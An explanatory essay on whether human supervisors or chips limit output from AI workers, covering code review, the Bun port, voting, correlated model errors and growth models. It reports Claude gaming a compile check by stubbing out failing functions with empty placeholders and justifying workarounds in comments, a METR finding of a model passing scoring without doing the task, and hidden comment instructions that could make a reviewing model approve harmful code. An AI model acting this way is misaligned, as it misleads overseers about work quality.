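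On GitHub, much of the gain in output from AI tools disappears before colleagues have anything to review. Developers who adopt all three kinds of tool write 17.3 times as many lines of code but open only 2.5 times as many pull requests, so the gain shrinks by a factor of about seven. It shrinks by a further factor of 1.9 between pull requests and releases. AI agents tend to write longer code for the same job, which explains part of the early drop. Developers also have to check and assemble the code before they submit it, a form of oversight that hiring more reviewers wouldn't speed up.

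A company may also run out of clear ideas about what to build. Jellyfish, which supplied Chen and Stratton's data, lists requirements, design, testing, deployment and coordination between teams as other possible limits. It also suggests that engineers may spend the time they save on extra tests or improving old code, which don't count as new features.

Companies' own choices are weak evidence that planning was not the main shortage. Chen and Stratton's earlier analysis of 17 million tasks at 500 companies, *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, found that the share of tasks suited to AI, mostly coding, rose from 54% to about 55% after companies adopted AI. One might expect companies short of planning to move engineers into it, and they didn't. In the later study, they did move people into code review. But the earlier analysis covered only interactive tools, and product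 managers may do much of the planning.

Some of the gap between code and releases may close with time. Developers may ship code weeks or months after writing it, and autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025 (Quartz, 2026). On GitHub, releases increased gradually after developers adopted agents. At the company with the target, the effect on pull requests grew from about 1.5-fold after three months of AI use to twofold after nine. Short studies of companies could therefore underestimate the eventual gain in output.

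Removing one limit may also just expose the next. According to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, an engineer told Chen and Stratton in an interview that there is only ever one bottleneck at a time, so when coding speeds up, the bottleneck moves somewhere else. A company that doubled its reviewers might find that its testers or its customers couldn't keep up.

Customer uptake already seems to be a limit. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four online stores. Since mid-2025 the number had risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and more mildly on Google Play, with little change on SourceForge, a site for open-source software. But total use of new programs in their first three months did not rise in any of the four stores, and a larger share of the programs failed to find even a modest audience. The new programs may be poor, or people may need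 time to discover them. Either way, their makers had already got them past review and into the stores, so more reviewers would have increased the supply of programs without necessarily adding users.

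## How far can machines do the checking?

An automated check accepts or rejects work without a person. It can be a test that runs the work and checks the result, a vote among several attempts, or a second model that reviews the work. If these checks were good enough, a firm could double its AI workers without adding reviewers, though someone would still have to verify the checks.

### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

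Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI workers translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner, who created Bun, was the only engineer supervising the work.

He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. After a trial on three files, he ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Typically one copy wrote code, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied their corrections.

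The first full translation didn't run. The Rust compiler, which turns the code into a program, found about 16,000 errors, and the workflows divided the list among the copies. The copies then worked through Bun's tests. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

When something went wrong, Sumner usually corrected the workflow instead of the code. Early on, for example, copies of Claude were disrupting each other's work with version-control commands. He had Claude add a ban on those commands to the shared instructions, which fixed the problem for every copy. This helps explain how one person could supervise 64 AI workers.

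The computation would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, or roughly 6,000 hours in total. Even if he worked 16 hours on each of the 11 days, his 176 hours would be 3% of that, compared with the review fraction of 27% in GDPval. But the year is his estimate, and the 176 hours leave out repairs after the merge, including fixing 19 known regressions (things that worked before the port and then broke).

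Sumner has reasons to present the project favorably, since he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model. But some outside evidence suggests that the result works. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun.

### Who pays for the tests?

The port was possible mainly because Bun already had an extensive test suite, with 60,624 tests on Linux that make about 1.4 million checks. The tests are written in TypeScript instead of Zig, so they could run unchanged on the new version. The old program also served as a complete specification, and reviewers could compare each translated file with the original.

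A new feature has no earlier version to compare it with, and nobody can write tests for it until someone decides what it should do. Bun's developers had built up their tests over several years, so people did much of the oversight for the Bun port years before it began. If each test took ten minutes to write, the suite took about 10,100 hours, more than the 6,000 hours Sumner estimates for porting Bun by hand. A firm that had to write all those tests for a single port would spend more time than it saved. The tests are worth writing when a firm can run them again after every later change.

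AI workers can write tests too, but people still have to review the tests unless failure is obvious, as it is when a program crashes. Bun's team looks for crashes with a fuzzer, a program that feeds unusual input to other programs. After 100 billion runs, the fuzzer had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which Claude wrote and people reviewed.

A program can pass a set of tests and still fail in cases the tests leave out. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language write a program from the same specification. They kept the 48 programs that passed all of 200 random tests, then ran each on a million more. The average program failed 387 of these (about 0.04%). A program with that failure rate has a 93% chance of passing the first 200 tests.

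A formal proof avoids this gap because it covers every possible input, but it can still prove the wrong thing. Ron and colleagues traced many failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. If an AI worker misreads such a passage when formalizing it, the proof can be valid even though the program is wrong.

### Passing the test without doing the task

AI workers sometimes pass a check in a way that defeats its purpose. When Sumner asked for all of Bun's code to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders that compiled but did nothing. Claude also added long comments to justify its workarounds, so Sumner told the copies of Claude reviewing the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it. The behavior stopped within hours. Before merging the new version, he also checked that the tests were really running.

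METR's June 2026 result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows that the problem also occurs in formal evaluations, where a model can pass automated scoring without doing the task as intended.

False passes matter most on hard tasks. Suppose 5% of attempts solve a task and another 1% pass its test by a trick. If a firm keeps running attempts and uses the first one that passes, it gets a fake solution one time in six. If only 0.5% of attempts solve a harder task and 1% still pass by a trick, it gets a fake solution two times in three. Running more copies at once produces a passing result sooner but doesn't make it more likely to be real.

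### Voting on a million small steps

When nobody has written a test, a firm can run the same task several times and take the most common answer. If three independent attempts are each wrong 1% of the time, at least two of them will be wrong only 0.03% of the time. At that rate per step, a million steps would still contain about 300 errors. With five attempts, the majority is wrong about 0.001% of the time.

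Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a stricter rule. Their system keeps asking for answers until one leads every other by m votes. If each attempt is wrong with probability e, and all the wrong attempts give the same answer (the worst case), then:

**chance of choosing the right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + (e ÷ (1 − e))^m)**

The table applies this to a task of about a million steps, with the smallest lead that gives at least a 95% chance of getting every step right.

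| Error rate per attempt | Lead needed | Average attempts per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 3 |
| 1% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 8 | 10 |
| 30% | 20 | 50 |

In theory, even a model that is wrong 30% of the time could finish the task without anyone checking the steps, using 50 times the computation of a single attempt. The required lead in votes grows slowly with the length of the task, because each extra vote in the lead divides the error rate by about the same factor.

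Meyerson and colleagues tried this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models had previously failed beyond five or six disks when one copy had to write out every move. Meyerson's team instead asked the model for a single move per request. Each prompt contained the current position and a strategy, and the model returned the move and the new position.

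The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong, and accepted an answer only once it led by three votes. They also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these often came from confused reasoning. The system got every move right.

### What voting requires

The experimenters had already done the hard part by choosing the strategy and dividing the puzzle into moves. Each move also had one right answer that software could compare exactly. If three AI workers each write a good market report, the reports will differ, and the software will have no matching answers to count. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested how well a model can carry out a plan, not whether it can come up with one.

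Each vote also has to cover only a few steps. If a model gets 99% of steps right and a firm holds votes only on finished 500-step pieces, the model needs about 150 attempts on average to produce even one correct version. Meyerson and colleagues show that the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per vote.

Work can also lose information as it passes from one copy to the next. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models this loss separately from errors within each step. If each handoff has a one in 1,000 chance of losing something essential, the chance of getting through 1,000 handoffs without such a loss is about 37%, however good the voting is. For a million steps, the chance of loss at each handoff has to be around one in a million to give the same odds. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle allows a rate that low because a list of disk positions contains everything the next copy needs,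 but a summary of a legal dispute may leave out a detail that later matters.

Voting also fails on steps where the model is wrong more often than it is right. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a question 60% of the time, and an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the wrong answer wins 77% of the time. Raising the required lead to ten increases that to 98%. A single such step can ruin a long task. In the puzzle, one move took 18 rounds of voting, and the first two answers were both wrong on more moves than chance would predict. Discarding long or badly formatted answers reduced the number of such moves.

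### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A firm might try to make errors independent by using models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. This agreement was higher between models from the same company, but also between accurate models from different companies.

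Some of this overlap may come from flaws in the questions. If an answer key contains a mistake, every model that gives the right answer will appear to make the same error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists such flaws as one possible reason GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some confident wrong answers, although its sample was too small to show that they did so more often than chance.

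In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how often 38 models gave the same wrong answers on ten benchmarks, correcting for how tempting each wrong answer was. A score of 0 means that two models share wrong answers only as often as chance predicts, and 1 is the maximum. Pairs with the most similar writing patterns averaged 0.17, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.09. Choosing dissimilar models may therefore reduce shared errors considerably without eliminating them. These scores understate the problem for a supervisor, because the correction removes agreement on wrong answers that attract most models, and an extra reviewer is least likely to catch those.

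Majority voting is much less accurate when models make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one. A majority vote of 15 models with independent errors would be right about 95% of the time, even if each model were right only 70% of the time.

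The results for code are somewhat better. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, slightly less than half the gain that independent errors would have produced. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

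Ron and colleagues found a larger benefit when they combined their programs in groups of three and took the majority output. Average failures fell from 387 per million cases to 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been below one. About 68% of the groups had no failures, so the rest averaged about 416, no better than a single program. In those groups, two programs probably had the same fault and outvoted the third.

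Human programmers also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. The experiment was modeled on one from 1986, in which Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write the program. The students' versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Replacing a reviewing model with a person therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors, although a person may miss different things from a model.

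### A second model as reviewer

A model can review work that tests or voting can't check. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (71%). But the grader only had to judge which of two deliverables was better, so it could rank two reports correctly while missing a wrong figure in both.

Suppose an AI worker gets 10% of its outputs wrong and a reviewing model catches 90% of those errors. Then 1% of outputs are still wrong after review. A second, equally good reviewer would reduce that to 0.1% if its misses were independent of the first one's. The table shows what happens if some errors are invisible to every reviewer and each reviewer independently catches 90% of the rest.

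| Share of errors that no reviewer can see | Wrong after one reviewer | After two | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 3.7% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| 60% | 6.4% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

If 10% of errors are invisible to all reviewers, adding reviewers can't bring the share of wrong outputs below 1%. That is above the break-even error rate of 0.85% in Lijo's example, so a person would still have to check the work.

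Kim and colleagues' 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't correspond to the last row. Suppose a reviewing model works out its own answer and flags any disagreement. If it fails on half of the items the worker got wrong, and gives the worker's wrong answer on 60% of those, then 30% of the errors get through. The figure of one half is an assumption, and reviewers may do better, because finding a fault can be easier than avoiding it. Sumner's writers and reviewers were all copies of Claude, but the reviewers saw only the proposed change and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught serious memory errors in code that compiled and looked plausible.

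Using a different model as the reviewer seems to help a little. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), another top-tier model had the best score of any single reviewer, but its lead over a fresh copy of the original model wasn't statistically significant. Smaller models did no better than the original. One review from the original model and one from a different model together caught more errors than two from the original. So a firm that wants a review from a different model probably still has to pay for a strong one.

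Reviewing models also raise false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models often reject correct code, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) argues that researchers should judge a reviewer by comparing the final program with the first draft and counting both the errors it fixed and those it introduced, not by whether its comments sound plausible.

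Even an imperfect machine reviewer can save people a lot of time if they check only the outputs it flags. Suppose 10 of 100 outputs are wrong, and the reviewer flags nine of them along with nine correct ones. A person then has to check 18 outputs instead of 100. At GDPval's review fraction, this raises the supervision span from 3.7 AI workers to about 21. If the reviewer instead flags half of the correct outputs, the span is only about 7.

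### AI review in use

The Bun port is the largest documented case of AI review among these examples, but it can't show how good the reviewers were. Sumner describes bugs they caught but doesn't report how many they missed or how often they were wrong. The compiler and the tests also caught errors that got past the reviewers, and he read much of the code himself.

At the company with the doubled pull-request target, AI review spread to most changes while human review declined, and the share of reverted changes stayed stable. That is encouraging, but the company had no comparison group that kept full human review.

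Human review of AI-written code has become more common on public GitHub projects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025, more than half of merged pull requests by AI agents had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written pull requests. Developers may have learned that skipping review was unwise, or begun giving agents more important work.

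But much of this review isn't independent. The developer who started the agent was the only person to examine 40% of the agents' pull requests, and the equivalent figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the trend in independent review depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. They also analyzed thousands of blog posts and forum discussions, and concluded that AI's effect on software quality depends on the team's expertise and how it organizes review. The posts and discussions show what practitioners believe, but they can't establish that AI reviewers catch as many errors as people do.

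### Should people stop reviewing code?

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that machines should do most code review. He thinks AI agents can find defects, enforce a consistent style and explain changes to the team at lower cost than human reviewers. He also thinks that requiring people to approve code written by agents is a dead end, because reviewers can't keep up and start approving whatever looks right. People would remain responsible for high-risk changes, major design decisions and regulated code.

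The criticism of human review has good support. In the experiments described earlier, programmers caught only 39% of silent defects, and users of a coding agent approved nearly every action it requested. Monperrus also cites Microsoft research concluding that reviews rarely find deep errors in a program's logic. A machine reviewer could therefore match an ordinary human one without being excellent.

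The case that machines can take over is weaker. The paper presents no new experiment, and much of its evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents repair real programs and pass if the result passes its tests. A high score shows that a model can fix problems when tests exist, but not that it can notice an error the tests miss. The claim that agents can replace discussion between colleagues is also hard to evaluate, and Monperrus accepts that teams may need other ways to pass on informal knowledge.

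He recognizes that a model may overlook the kinds of errors it tends to make. His main remedy for missed defects is to require agreement among several independent agents, perhaps based on different models. But his experiment with Ron and Baudry, from the same month, found that failures coincided in 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting still helped on average, which supports using several reviewers, but their agreement isn't enough for important work because some groups failed together.

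Monperrus would also call in a person when an agent reports uncertainty, but there is little evidence that agents reliably detect their own errors. He concedes that someone could hide instructions to the reviewing model in a code comment and get it to approve a harmful change, and there is no complete defense against this.

Catalini, Hui and Wu warn that machine checking can raise apparent reliability without raising real reliability. Suppose 30% of an AI worker's errors are undetectable by any available model, as in the third row of the table above. Five reviews would remove almost all the errors that models can detect. A sixth model would find nothing wrong, and the firm might report nearly perfect work while 3% of its outputs were still wrong.

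Kim and colleagues observed a similar effect when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. A firm that relied on such a grader could therefore reject a real improvement.

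To find the hidden errors, the firm has to compare some outputs with evidence that doesn't come from a model, such as a careful human audit or what happened after a customer used the work. The number of audits doesn't have to grow with output. Until the model or the work changes, about 350 clean audits are enough for the 0.85% threshold, whether the firm produces ten thousand outputs or ten million.

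## Does total output then grow with supervisors or with chips?

A firm that is short of supervisors can hire them from another firm, but an economy has to train more people, move them from other work or reduce the time that checking takes. If it can expand oversight capacity as fast as the number of AI workers grows, output can keep growing with the number of chips.

### Two costs for every task

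In the model by Catalini and colleagues, from February 2026, every task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify:

**cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)**

**cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience**

The feedback delay is the time until it becomes clear whether a result was right. A compiler finds an error in milliseconds, but it may take years to learn that an investment was bad. The review fraction, by contrast, counts only the time someone spends checking. Catalini and colleagues include the whole delay because someone remains responsible for an undiscovered error the whole time. They divide by experience because an expert can often foresee how work will turn out.

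A firm automates a task when a machine can do it for less than a person's wage, and verifies the result when verification costs less than the task's verification budget. Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour, the feedback delay is two hours, and the expert scores 4 on some scale of experience. Verification then costs $50, which is within a budget of $60. If the firm can only hire someone with a score of 3 at the same wage, verification costs $67, which exceeds the budget.

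The "measurability gap" is the share of all tasks that machines can do cheaply but people cannot afford to verify. Suppose that machines are cheaper than people on 40 of 100 tasks, and people can afford to verify 30 of those. If more chips raise the 40 to 80, and people can afford to verify 45 of those, verified work grows by half, but the gap widens from 10% of tasks to 35%.

### When others bear the loss

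Firms may deploy AI on those 35 tasks anyway. Catalini and colleagues call the result a "Trojan Horse" externality, meaning work that looks productive but fails to do what people wanted, at a cost that falls partly on others:

**wasted AI labor = total AI labor × unverified share × misaligned share**

If a firm uses 1,000 units of AI labor and leaves 40% unverified, and 20% of the unverified labor goes against what people intended, the firm wastes 80 units. The model subtracts this waste from what the economy could otherwise consume or invest.

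As in Lijo's formula, a firm checks too little when others bear part of the loss. If it bears none of the loss, its verification budget falls to the minimum. Liability and insurance can therefore increase the amount of verified work even if no one gets better at checking.

### What Catalini and colleagues prove and what they assume

The equations imply that, with enough computing power, machines become cheaper than people on every task. They also imply that the verifiable share can never exceed the share that people can afford to check, and that a larger verification budget can't lower the verifiable share. But the widening gap depends on the assumption that computing power lowers the cost of automation but not of human verification. Catalini and colleagues allow machines to check other machines, but they assume a large penalty for shared errors instead of estimating one.

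In this model, more computing power alone can only add tasks to the verifiable share, as in the example, where 30 became 45. The share shrinks only if people lose experience, and Catalini and colleagues get that result by assuming that automation reduces the work people learn from.

They also write that realized value is "strictly capped by society's verification bandwidth", but their production equations contain no such cap. The verifiable share is a share of task types, and it doesn't fall when a firm runs more copies on the same task. In the model, a firm could therefore double its copies on a verifiable task and double its verified output without extra checking time. The paper mentions that judging a hundred agents at once takes more time than judging one, but the equations don't include this. A shortage of experts could still limit output by raising their wages, but the core model treats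 wages as fixed.

The equations also combine human steering with measurable work, including verified AI labor, at an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the two have equal weight and humans do a negligible share of the measurable work, 100 times as much verified AI labor gives ten times as much effective labor from the same people. At the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software, effective labor would rise by at most 26%. So the model explains why firms may check too little, but it doesn't establish that supervisors limit output.

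The paper has no empirical test of the whole model. Its examples, such as Zillow's losses from an automated house-pricing system in 2021, show that unverified automation can be expensive, but not how large the gap is or whether it is growing.

### A limit from the tasks people still do

Weak-link models give a firmer basis for a human limit. In these models a product needs many different tasks, and plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask how much output would rise if machines did some tasks in unlimited quantity and nothing else changed:

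**largest possible gain = (1 ÷ remaining share)^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))**

The remaining share is the fraction of total cost spent on tasks machines haven't taken over, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. In one of their examples, machines take over all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, output rises by only about 19% (the draft gives 18%).

The formula excludes any further work by the people who used to do the automated tasks. If they all move to the remaining tasks and are equally good at them, the gain is multiplied by 1 ÷ remaining share. The last column of the table includes this factor, for an economy in which people initially did all the work.

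| Share of work still needing people | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 0.3, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 1.2× | 1.5× | 3.4× | 1.8× |
| 50% | 1.3× | 2× | 8× | 2.7× |
| 20% | 2.0× | 5× | 125× | 10× |
| 5% | 3.6× | 20× | 8,000× | 72× |

The limit depends so heavily on σ that a modest error in estimating σ can change the forecast completely. At σ = 1 there is no limit, which is why the equations of Catalini and colleagues don't produce one. When σ is below 1 and machines do their tasks in unlimited quantity, doubling the number of people on the remaining tasks doubles output, and adding chips doesn't increase it.

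Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 partly because studies of capital and labor usually find values below 1. They also cite the share of income going to computers, which has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000 even though computing power has grown enormously. If computing power were a good substitute for everything else, that share should have risen.

In their simulations, automation raises growth gradually. If it continues at its historical pace, income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the current trend. The results for the next 75 years are nearly the same whether people remain necessary for 3% of tasks forever or machines eventually do everything. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only after machines take over the last human tasks. These figures come from a preliminary draft, and the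 historical data behind them rely on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks machines had taken over and when.

In a simple simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*), full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to explosive growth within six years, because better AI speeds up research and higher output funds more of it. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough. But research isn't fully automated if people still have to check it, so the simulation leaves out the limit imposed by human oversight. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth accelerates only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links.

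### Can displaced workers become supervisors?

The values in the last column of the table are much higher than those in the first because people can move to the remaining tasks. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, study this movement by adding AI to Garicano's hierarchies, in which workers handle routine problems and pass the rest to specialists.

When AI can work independently but knows only as much as an ordinary worker, the most knowledgeable specialists switch to supporting AI workers. The remaining human workers need someone else to help them, so some of them become specialists. The economy then has more specialists, but the new ones know less than the old ones did. When AI knows as much as a specialist, people turn to it for help, and some human specialists go back to routine work. Better AI can therefore reduce both the supply of human supervisors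 and the need for them.

Suppose 100 people do a job by hand, and AI workers can now do it if someone reviews every result. Each review takes 27% as long as doing the work by hand, which is GDPval's review fraction. If all 100 people can review, they can oversee 370 AI workers working at human pace. If only 40 have the skill, they can oversee 148, and the other 60 continue by hand, for a total of 208 workers. Training those 60 to review would add 162 workers' worth of output without a better model. After that, everyone is already reviewing, and output can grow further only if checking takes less time.

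Early evidence is consistent with some movement of this kind. At the 700 software companies that Chen and Stratton studied, the share of employees who reviewed code rose by 14% after the companies adopted agents. Ide and Talamàs cite a 2022 survey in which merger lawyers reported that AI had freed junior colleagues from document review for more complex work. But neither finding shows how well the new reviewers judge the work they check.

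The new supervisors may not need to know more than the AI overall. In *The Turing Valley* (2024), people and AI have different strengths and can solve problems together that neither could solve alone. Someone who knows a customer well may catch a more knowledgeable model's mistake. Both this paper and Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is abundant relative to human time, so neither is evidence that people are in fact the scarce input.

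### Will there be enough experts?

Supervisors usually learn to recognize mistakes by doing the work first. Catalini and colleagues call the loss of this training the "Missing Junior Loop", and in their core model:

**long-run experience = (practice at work + simulated practice) ÷ rate at which experience fades**

If AI halves the practice people get at work and nothing replaces it, their experience eventually halves too, but slowly. If experience fades by 5% a year, it would fall by a quarter in about 14 years, and verification would then cost a third more at the same wage. The 5% is an illustrative assumption, and nobody has measured the rate for people who supervise AI.

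In the core model, time spent checking AI work builds no experience, which seems too pessimistic. A junior who finds and explains an AI's error learns something, although less than one who solves the whole problem alone. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) makes an even stricter assumption, that juniors become seniors only through unassisted practice on work the AI can't do. Training then declines because juniors delegate more and because there is less work that the AI can't do. A firm can still train seniors by giving some of that work to juniors, but it has to accept lower quality in the meantime.

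Juniors may also lose the work they trade for training. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models an arrangement in which novices work for experts in exchange for learning from them. Much of what an expert knows is hard to write down, so a novice can't buy it through an ordinary contract. If AI does the novice's work more cheaply, the expert has less reason to take on a novice, even if the economy will need more experts later.

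According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% from 2024, although overall employment data don't show large job losses. This is evidence that fewer people are entering the profession, but it doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause or that today's reviewers have become worse. Most of these reviewers learned the work before AI could do it, so a shortage of experienced reviewers would appear years after the fall in hiring.

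Catalini and colleagues think AI could help replace the lost training by generating realistic practice cases, as flight simulators do for pilots. But they argue that simulation can train people only up to the current limit of knowledge, since a machine could learn any task that people can simulate perfectly.

Experts' corrections can also reduce the need for experts. When a lawyer fixes a contract written by AI, the correction can become training data for the next model. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse" because it makes the expert's job easier to automate. Their core model leaves out this effect, so they can't say whether the number of supervisors will fall faster than the need for them.

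### Are chips or people scarce now?

Human time in general is not scarce yet. Ide and Talamàs cite data showing that over 100 million people in the United States worked in knowledge-based jobs at the end of 2024. If each of them spent an hour a day on oversight, even the 300 million digital workers at the top of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI would each get 20 minutes a day.

The time available to oversee each copy could shrink quickly. If the number of copies grew 13-fold a year, in line with falling AI costs, Epoch's median of seven million would become about 1.2 billion in two years, and the same 100 million hours would give each copy only five minutes a day. This assumes firms keep spending the same amount and use all the savings to run more copies of the same quality. If they bought better models instead, there would be fewer copies and each might need less attention.

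Firms' spending on each input also shows which is scarce. Jones and Tonetti use a standard result that, in a competitive market, 1% more of an input raises output by 1% multiplied by that input's share of total cost. At the software company studied by He and colleagues, Claude Code cost $856 a month per developer in April 2026. A developer at $150 an hour costs about $24,000 a month, so Claude Code made up about 3% of the total. By this measure, 1% more computation would raise output by 0.03%, and 1% more developer time would raise it by 0.97%.

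Computation accounts for much more of the cost at OpenAI. The median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October at list prices. For an eight-hour day, computation would be two thirds of the combined cost of researcher and agents if the researcher costs $150 an hour, or 38% at $500 an hour. These figures are rough because firms are still working out how much AI to use. OpenAI's bill per researcher was only about $600 a day in late August, according to a chart that Willison describes.

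Such rapid growth suggests that these researchers are not severely short of chips, but OpenAI may give its own staff priority over customers. Public signs of a chip shortage are often ambiguous. A provider that limits usage may be short of chips, or it may be preventing heavy users on a fixed-price plan from costing more than they pay. It would be a stronger sign of a shortage if customers couldn't get more computation even at full price.

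The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that GitHub was struggling to expand capacity fast enough as developers and agents submitted 275 million commits a week. This suggests a shortage of equipment, but GitHub mainly needs ordinary servers to store and process code, so it is weak evidence about the supply of AI chips. The same article identifies human code review as the bottleneck at Anthropic.

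### Why AI research hasn't doubled in speed

AI laboratories are a useful test because they have the best models, many skilled supervisors and more chips than almost anyone else. If running more AI workers were enough, their research should have sped up enormously. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that models reproduced about 20% of published results on one benchmark in 2024 and nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later. Yet Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). By then Claude was writing a large majority of the code the company merged.

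If research is less than twice as fast, it still takes more than half the original time. Some of that time goes to choosing questions, checking code and interpreting results, which more supervisors could help with, and some goes to waiting for experiments, which more chips could shorten. In METR's NanoGPT tests, experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, so a shortage of chips could slow research even if nobody had to check the agents' work.

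Estimates of research speed are also uncertain. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* questioned Anthropic's use of staff surveys in its February 2026 report, because people are poor at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. It also objected that research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it. The review predates the August figure, and Anthropic may since have improved its methods. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* adds that almost all the evidence on this subject comes from what companies choose to release.

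Even a modest speedup could grow if better models help researchers build still better ones. If each improvement leads to another 80% as large, the improvements die out after adding up to five times the first one. If each leads to another 110% as large, they keep growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, breaks this feedback into separate effects. According to METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a summary by two of the paper's authors, the most uncertain effect is the extent to which better models speed up the discovery of better algorithms.

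The summary gives several reasons why an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data, experiments and the computing power to train and run models. Most of these reasons involve chips, and none is a shortage of human supervisors. The authors don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. They describe their own numerical estimates as very loose.

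The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes an Anthropic scenario in which people keep directing the work. Companies of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, so each person would direct as much work as 100 to 1,000 people do. Supervising that much work requires AI workers that rarely fail and automated checks good enough that people see little besides the failures.

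### Which input limits output

The table applies these results to different kinds of work, assuming customers want more of each. "Reliability" means how often today's AI workers succeed without help, and the last column gives the input that would raise output most.

| Kind of work | Reliability | Cost of human checking | Automated checks | What limits output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a program that already has thorough tests | Moderate | Low, because tests do most of it | Strong | Chips, once people have written the tests |
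| Answering routine customer questions | High enough for cheap, reversible errors | Higher than the cost of most errors | Weak, but customers report some errors | Chips |
| Adding features to a large program | Moderate | High | Partial, since tests miss some defects | Supervisors who know the program |
| Writing legal or business reports | Moderate | High | Weak | Supervisors with expert knowledge |
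| Week-long tasks that usually fail | Low | High, and repeated for each attempt | Weak | Skilled people, who may do better working by hand |
| AI research with measurable results | Moderate | Moderate | Strong, apart from lucky results and tricks | Chips for experiments, then people to choose what to pursue |
| Long tasks with nearly perfect AI workers that report their own failures | Very high | Low per task | Strong | Chips, until writing instructions fills people's time |
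| Decisions where a rare error could be disastrous | High, but hard to prove | Very high | Not trustworthy enough alone | Supervisors, and limits on what the AI may do |
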